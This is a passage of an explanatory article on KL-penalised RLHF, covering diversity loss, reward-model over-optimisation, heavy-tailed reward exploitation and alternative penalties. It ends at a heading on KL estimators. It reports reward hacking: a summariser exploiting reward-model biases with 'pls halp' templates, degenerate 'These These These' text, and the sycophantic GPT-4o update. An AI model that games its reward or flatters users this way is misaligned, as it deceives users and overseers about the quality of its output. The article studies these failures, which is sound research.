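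If the original model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 5%, its average success rate on a single attempt is 27.5%, and it would almost certainly solve both given 100 attempts at each. If training raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem however often it tries.

The exact optimum would not make a model lose the ability to solve problems used in training. With rewards of 0 and 1, it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β)/Z. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the original model sometimes gets the answer wrong, so even rare correct answers become more likely. If a model does lose the ability to solve a training problem, either training only approximated the optimum or it used no penalty. On new problems, the result also depends on how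 the network generalises, which the formula does not cover.

### Changing the reward to protect variety

Some researchers have included variety in the reward, as Christiano suggested. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that trained models to write test prompts for other models, and added measures of similarity in wording and meaning to the training. This made the prompts more varied, so they covered more test cases. The paper also describes earlier work that replaced the reverse KL with other divergences, which increased variety but made the model follow preferences somewhat less closely.

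GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the optimum gives all good texts the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good text. From the good texts in a batch, it picks the one that is likeliest under the original model, called the anchor z. Every good text y then gets the reward

r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

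The second term adds reward to rare texts to offset their rarity. In the three-continuation example with β = 0.5 and a threshold of 2, the cheerful continuation is the anchor and keeps its reward of 2, while the joyful one's reward becomes 2 + 0.5 × ln 9, or 3.10. The target probabilities of the three continuations change from 0.03, 0.14 and 0.84 to 0.08, 0.46 and 0.46. The drawback is that the method ignores differences in quality above the threshold.

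In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both answers about equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real users, using a reward model to score its answers, and tested it on creative questions. The table compares MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which use each answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

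| Model | Score from a second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

All four training methods made the wording more varied and the meaning less varied, so whether diversity was lost depends on the measure. MARA scored best on quality and wording but did not restore the original variety of meaning. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version suggests an improvement there, and even that difference is uncertain.

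Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the current group of samples, which removes the advantage of being common. In their idealised setting, this leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. In their test on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the modified version covered all four. The distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a larger grid with 16 good regions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

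This method requires outcomes that can be counted. Two stories are almost never identical, so each would have the same frequency in a group, and dividing the rewards by that frequency would leave their relative sizes unchanged. To use the method for happy stories, researchers would first have to decide which stories count as the same outcome, such as those that end at a wedding.

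## At what point does a higher score stop meaning better text?

Even perfect training on the penalised objective only finds the best policy for the reward in use. In RLHF, that reward is a learned score called the proxy reward. It is meant to predict the gold reward, which is the standard that matters, such as people's own judgement of a text. Training usually raises both rewards at first. Later, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called over-optimisation.

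Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course. An over-optimised policy earns high scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect quality.

### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation with human labellers. They used one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters to train several policies to summarise Reddit posts, varying the weight β of the KL penalty. The labellers then compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by the posts' authors. The table shows how far three of these policies moved from the starting model.

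| β | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats |
| 0.05 | 19.0 nats |

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that light optimisation against a reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones.

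The project trained its final policies with a later reward model and a β of 0.05. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended 18 nats from the starting model, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 14 nats and 70%. On this task, then, a policy could move this far and still write good summaries.

One over-optimised policy reached 250 nats, or more than 5 nats per token for a summary of under 48 tokens. When a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to start gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its other summaries followed much the same template, saying that someone "stubbornly" did something, often despite a "reasonable compromise offer???", and ending with an obscene demand for change and "pls" or "pls halp". The researchers noted that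 these summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts.

The pleas for help may have come from a small bias in the reward model. In a separate test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not usually ask for advice. A reward model of the same size gave the summaries with the question a higher score about 66% of the time. About two-thirds of the dataset came from forums on relationships, where such questions are common. This bias would rarely matter when comparing two ordinary summaries, but reinforcement learning can train the language model to exploit it in every summary.

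### A large model in place of the labellers

Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the gold reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions and always chose the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these choices and kept the rest for testing.

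They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled them to have a variance of 1. Most experiments had no KL penalty.

The gold model also makes mistakes. The paper gives answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", each of which a small proxy picked as the best of n attempts.

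| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly scored the pothole above the sponge. Its scores for a single question fluctuate, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The experiment shows how a proxy's scores diverge from those of the gold model that labelled its training data, but not whether people would agree with the gold model.

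### Best-of-n sampling

The riddle answers came from best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It needs no training, and a short formula gives its KL divergence from the original model.

Let u be the share of the original model's texts that score below a given text. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has a probability of uⁿ. Its density is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

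KL = log n + (n − 1) × E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The formula is exact if no two draws can tie, and otherwise it gives too high a value.

| n | KL |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats |
| 4 | 0.64 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats |

For large n, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Reaching Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats for happy stories would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

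Stiennon and colleagues used the method to compare reward models with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than when they used a reward model.

### The fitted curves

With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

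Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried were less accurate at large divergences or needed an extra coefficient.

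The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd

This illustration uses invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

| KL | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
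|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 3 | **0.90** | 0.86 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | **1.11** |
| 403 | 20.1 | – | 0 |

Bold marks the peaks, and dashes mark distances that would take more than 10²⁴ samples to reach. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score declines gradually after its peak, returning to its starting level only at e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak.

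Reinforcement learning also used much more KL than best-of-n in the experiments, about ten times as much by Lambert's estimate. Best-of-n can only choose among texts that the original model wrote. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the latest policy, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may change the text in ways that affect neither score. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern. At equal average reward, human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally good, but the PPO policy was further from the starting model.

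A KL of 10 nats can therefore mean mild optimisation with one method and heavy optimisation with another. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score for the same gain in the gold score, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises the peak gold score from 1.11 to 1.88.

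More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 choices for each style, which is above this threshold, and happiness is probably easier to learn than the quality of answers to general instructions.

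Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. Both peaked at nearly the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Lambert lists larger policies as a possible remedy for over-optimisation. This comparison gives that idea little support, though it covered only two sizes.

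### The penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different weights, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same KL, they found no measurable difference in gold score between penalised and unpenalised policies, which suggests that the penalty did not steer training towards better text. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point.

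Suppose an unpenalised run reaches a KL divergence of 20 nats and continues to 100, while a penalised run settles at 20. According to this result, the final penalised policy is about as good as the unpenalised policy was at 20 nats. The researchers therefore likened the penalty to early stopping, which means ending training before quality declines.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL. This agrees with the theory, because the target distribution has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at the same KL from the original model. A penalty discourages changes that increase KL without raising the proxy score. But there is no theoretical guarantee about the gold score, and in this experiment it was no higher with the penalty. The gap between the two scores was larger with the penalty, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments.

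In the measurements of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty reduced over-optimisation only by keeping the KL distance small. This conflicts with Lambert's textbook, which states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance.

Limiting the distance is still useful. Without a limit, a model trained by Ziegler and colleagues wrote "These These These". A penalty can also hold a policy near a chosen distance while training continues, whereas early stopping requires someone to notice the right moment. Lambert calls the KL penalty the main tool against over-optimisation in practice, which fits the result if the penalty works by controlling distance. With either method, developers have to find a good distance by checking the text against something other than the proxy.

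The result may not fully apply to training for a single attribute. The gold model scored overall answer quality, so the proxy could learn to penalise incoherent text. For happy stories, only the KL penalty could keep the text coherent. The gold model also scored one answer at a time, so the experiment could not show whether the penalty kept the answers varied.

Gao and colleagues warned that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training algorithm's settings. They mostly used PPO's default settings and varied the KL penalty for only one combination of policy and proxy.

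PPO also restrained the runs without an explicit KL penalty, because it limits each update. This limit acts as an implicit penalty on distance from a recent version of the policy, so the policy moves away from the original model much more slowly. The experiment therefore compared PPO's own limit with that limit plus an explicit penalty. The researchers did not know why the implicit limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. An algorithm without such a limit might benefit more from a penalty.

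### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues related their curves to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One version, called regressional Goodhart, needs only random error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean 0. For texts with a proxy score of s, the average gold score is

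E[X | proxy = s] = s × Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

If the gold score X has a variance of 1 and the error Z has a variance of 0.25, texts with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 2.4. The average is lower than 3 because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for errors that raise them. Texts with a proxy score of 4 still have a higher average gold score, 3.2, so this kind of error shrinks the gains but never reverses them. Errors with heavier tails can behave differently.

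The decline must therefore have another cause, and the researchers mainly suspected extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. On this reading, α reflects the loss from random error and β reflects the failures on unfamiliar text. The smaller β of larger proxies would then mean that they fail less on such text.

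Collecting new labels on the improved policy's outputs should reduce these failures. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of β × d × log k. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the peak score from 1.11 to 2.65 at the same total distance. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances measured in √KL add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

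### Evidence from newer models and human ratings

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also derived an upper limit on the gain. If the gold scores of the original model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at a KL of K can gain at most

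σ × √(2K)

This limit is 2 standard deviations at a KL of 2 nats and 4 standard deviations at 8 nats, so doubling the possible gain takes four times the KL. The limit explains why gains tend to grow with √KL even with a perfect reward.

The number of labelled comparisons, M, also limits the possible gain, which grows only with the square root of log M. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, and log M explained 99.0%. The square-root form fitted better for the two larger proxies. A single smooth curve fitted the whole range, with little sign of a threshold at 2,000 labels.

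This suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels would justify about 2.3 more nats. The theory explains why quality stops improving, but not why it then declines. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and an idealised form of KL-penalised training that reweights existing answers by exp(r/β), where β is the penalty weight. The peak followed the same pattern in both, but they did not train any policies by reinforcement learning.

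Human ratings support the first part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They reweighted each collection towards texts with high proxy scores and predicted how much the average human rating would rise:

gain ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. But Choi and colleagues derived it mathematically for small KL and could calculate A and B before any optimisation. A is √2 times the standard deviation of the human ratings times their correlation with the proxy, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 gives half the initial gain of a perfect one. B depends on whether the relationship between the ratings and the proxy weakens or strengthens among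 high-scoring texts.

The researchers calculated A and B from 30% of the texts and tested the prediction on the rest. The prediction was more accurate with both numbers than with A alone. But they tested it only up to a KL of 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two texts produces a KL of 0.19 nats. They also trained a model with Direct Preference Optimization, which can also lead to over-optimisation. Its scores from a reward model rose about half as much as they would under ideal reweighting at the same KL.

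Neither of these 2026 papers had people judge text beyond the peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL for policies and reward models of several sizes, but does not fit a law to those scores. The evidence is therefore stronger for the start of the curve than for any particular formula for the decline.

### When people's choices are also a proxy

Developers can look for over-optimisation without a gold model by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. Lambert describes how the AI company Anthropic did this in 2022, then optimised a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. If the score from the reward model used to optimise the policy rises faster than the other score, the policy is exploiting that model's particular errors. This method does not detect errors that both models learned from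 the labellers.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit. Their gold model stands in for human labels, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. By the time a policy reaches its highest gold score, it could already be past the point where it serves its users best.

This happened in a released product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward outweighed the main ones during reinforcement learning. The updated model agreed with almost anything, and when a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", it called this "incredibly powerful".

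The update did well in offline tests, and users in trial comparisons preferred it. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company withdrew the update three days after launch.

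## Can a small KL divergence hide a large failure?

A small KL divergence suggests that training has changed the model very little. But KL is an average over the trained model's texts, and a text that appears once in 100,000 samples barely affects that average, even if its reward is enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this matters. They write the learned reward U as

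U = V + X

where V is the true value of a text and X is the reward model's error. The protection that a KL penalty offers depends on the tails of these quantities, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

A distribution has a light tail if the chance of exceeding a value t falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−at), with a above zero, as t grows. The normal distribution has light tails, and values ten standard deviations above its mean practically never occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than any such exponential. Financial returns are an example, since a few extreme days can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

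### Rare texts with enormous scores

The central theorem assumes that the original model's texts have heavy-tailed rewards. Then for any average reward and any KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that divergence of the original model. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a reward threshold t and raising the total probability of texts that score above it.

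Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². One text in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this chance to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

A higher threshold gives the same gain for less.

| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | Added to average reward | KL |
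|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | at least about 10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | at least about 10 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00000001 | at least about 10 | 0.0000002 |

In each row, the chance rises to 10/t, which gives a KL divergence of about (10/t) × (ln(10t) − 1) nats. The logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

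The policy in the second row behaves like the original model in 99,999 of every 100,000 texts. If true value has light tails, its average can hardly rise or fall at such a small KL, so the extra reward comes almost entirely from error. A model trained for happiness could gain 10 points this way without its stories becoming any happier. Average true value could fall much further if harm has a heavy tail, for example if one output in 100,000 could cause a disaster.

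The theorem applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over texts. The same problem appears in the formula for the target distribution, where a heavy-tailed reward makes the sum Z infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Real models write texts of limited length, which makes Z finite, but a few extreme texts could still account for most of it.

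Such a policy exists, but training may not find it. With the tail in this example, if two million continuations were sampled from the original model, the same number as in the 2019 style experiments, about two would score above 1,000 and almost certainly none above a million. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and KL would more likely grow together under a fixed β.

They are more worried about training towards a KL target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the divergence is fixed, a policy can still gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may sacrifice the quality of its ordinary outputs to do so. They argue this informally and do not prove it.

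### How light tails limit the gain

The same method fails when the reward distribution has lighter tails. If the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), raising that chance to 10/t requires a KL divergence of close to 10 nats for any large t. With a normal distribution, the required divergence grows as t rises.

The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived then applies, so a KL of k nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2k), where σ is the reward's standard deviation. The best policy shifts the whole reward distribution upwards, and a shift of m gives a KL of m²/(2σ²) nats. The limit is 0.4 standard deviations at 0.08 nats and 0.017 at 0.00015 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar square-root bound for any distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

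Heavy tails are less dangerous for best-of-n sampling, which can't single out the most extreme texts at such a small KL divergence. With the 1/t² tail, choosing the better of two texts raises the average reward from 2 to 2.67, at a KL of 0.19 nats. The policy in the first row of the table gains far more reward with less than half the divergence. For tails of the form exp(−t^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best-of-n reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). It therefore cannot become arbitrarily large at a small n.

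### When a weaker penalty helps

Kwa and colleagues also show that the average true value of the optimal policy can rise without limit as β approaches zero. This happens when true value and error are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

This is because the target distribution multiplies each text's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If the error X is independent of the true value V, the factor exp(X/β) doesn't change the distribution of V, so true value improves as much as it would if the reward had no error. With normal distributions, the average of V rises by its variance divided by β. The gains below assume that V has a variance of 1 and X has a variance of 0.25.

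| β | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true value | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Error only reduces the gain, as in regressional Goodhart. Strictly, the argument holds only if Z is finite for every β, which is true for normal tails but not for exponential ones.

The independence condition is doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause failure. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on texts with a true value between −1 and 1, and none on other texts. A score above 10 is then more than 10¹⁶ times as likely to come from a large error on a mediocre text as from an excellent text. Nearly all texts above the threshold still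 have a true value of at most 1, however high the threshold is raised.

Dependence between error and quality could also explain why over-optimisation occurs with reward models that appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that texts with large reward errors may have features that people dislike, so quality falls as error rises.

### The tails of two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The OpenAssistant scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent a language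 model's output.

The researchers also ran a search that changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found was so unlikely under Llama that using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while adding only about 0.026 to the average reward. In the heavy-tail example, by contrast, a tiny divergence produces a large gain in reward.

The results make this failure less likely with reward models of this kind, but they don't rule it out. A sample of 30,000 is too small to tell us much about texts that occur once in a million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The error could also have heavy tails even if the total reward has light ones, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Future rewards may come from other sources that are known to have heavy tails, such as profits.

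A simple remedy is to cap the reward. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, a KL of k nats can change the average reward by at most √(2k), so a tiny divergence can't produce an enormous gain. Atari researchers have long clipped changes in the game score to this range. But a cap also removes real differences. A trading program, for example, would be penalized equally for a moderate loss and a huge one if both reached the cap. A cap also doesn't correct the ranking of texts. The sentiment classifier's probability can't exceed 100%, but it still gave "These These These" 99.97%.

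### Penalising large probability ratios

Some researchers have kept the unbounded reward and changed how they measure drift. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

χ²(π, π_ref) = E[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − 1, with y drawn from π

In the 1/t² example, the χ² divergence is about 100 in every row of the table, while the KL falls from 0.08 to 0.0000002. Raising the threshold therefore doesn't reduce the χ² divergence needed for the same gain. In general, the gain in average reward is at most √(χ² × variance of the reward under the original model). This limit helps only if the variance is finite, and a 1/t² tail is just heavy enough to make it infinite. A policy could still exploit such a tail by spreading its extra probability over many thresholds.

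Chi-squared also limits how much a reward model's mistakes can grow during training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that the error in a policy's average reward is at most

√(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution

The guarantee requires rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite chi-squared divergence. If the typical error is 0.1, a chi-squared divergence of 3 limits the error to 0.2. At a divergence of 99, the limit is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so the guarantee rules out no possible error.

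Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) used the same idea in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* to design χPO, a training method that changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the change adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under KL alone can make a text up to about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as before. With the added penalty, the limit is roughly 11 times, up to a constant factor.

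In their main example, the original model gives an ordinary answer with a true reward of 0.5 half the time. There are also two rare answers, one perfect and one worthless, and all remaining answers are worthless. Suppose each rare answer has a probability of 1 in 200. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither appears in the data, and the learned reward may then mistake the worthless one for the perfect one. The table applies the two formulas to this case. The original model's average true reward is 0.255.

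| β | Probability of the wrong answer, KL | True reward, KL | Probability of the wrong answer, mixed penalty | True reward, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.002 | 5% | 0.47 |

The KL penalty works well here if β is large enough, but a small mistake in choosing β ruins the policy. The mixed penalty is much less sensitive to such mistakes.

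Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The figures show how often GPT-4o, the judge, preferred each method's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The first row, which uses the standard setting, shows no significant difference. χPO also stayed much closer to the original model at the same β, so part of its advantage came from a stronger penalty. The theoretical guarantee assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent the optimal policy. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for general preferences, which may be circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A).

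Zhang and colleagues tested penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and a logarithmic form of chi-squared at order 2. They trained a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold standard. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and then levelled off.

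The heavy tails in the reward were artificial, because common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. All runs also used a penalty weight of 1. A Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the penalties differed in strength as well as type.

### Measuring where actions lead

Over many steps, small changes in a policy's actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose reward puts too much weight on cost. At each step it gives only slightly less insulin than the original controller, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares policies by occupancy, which is how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there.

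Their theory assumes that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, under the original policy. With each gain measured in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × ( learned gain − √( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) )

where χ² compares the occupancies. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a learned gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A learned gain below 0.6 guarantees nothing.

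The researchers estimated the divergence by training a network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three of their five tests, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic control | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no training | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
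| KL between actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL between occupancies | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared between occupancies | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |

For glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from comparing occupancies, and chi-squared added little. The chatbot wrote single replies, for which comparing occupancies is equivalent to comparing action probabilities. Its small gain from chi-squared is within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty's results at the weight that scored best on the true reward, which developers would not normally know.

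A KL penalty on occupancy does not solve the heavy-tail problem on its own. Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to this penalty.

### Correcting the reward

Any penalty on drift also discourages useful changes, and it leaves the mistaken reward in place. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue for adjusting the reward instead. They assume that the true rewards of all possible answers to a prompt differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total. For each set of rewards within this limit, a policy's regret is the gap between its average reward and that of the best policy for those rewards. Their method minimises the largest possible regret.

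The exact solution spreads probability over the continuations that could plausibly be best. In the earlier example, where the three continuations had rewards of 0, 2 and 4, it gives the following policies.

| δ | Neutral | Cheerful | Joyful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

This solution does not depend on the original model's probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. As δ grows, the policy approaches equal probability for every possible answer, and for real text almost all of those answers would be gibberish. The exact solution therefore cannot replace the KL penalty in keeping happy stories coherent.

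In practice, the algorithm samples answers from the current policy and adds a bonus to their rewards. It has no KL penalty, but δ increases with the measured KL, on the grounds that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the original model. The inequality behind this choice includes the exponential of the reward error, averaged under the original model. That average is infinite when the errors are heavy-tailed, so the justification fails in the case that worried Kwa and colleagues.

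In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic method, which maximises the worst possible reward and ignores regret, reached 0.79.

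## How is the KL penalty computed, and do common implementations get it right?

Training code cannot compute KL(π, π_ref) exactly because there are too many possible continuations to sum over. Without a length limit there are infinitely many, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The code instead estimates the divergence from the texts the policy generates during training.

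An estimate of the KL penalty can be correct on average and still push the model in the wrong direction, and some widely used training code has had this problem.

### Three estimators

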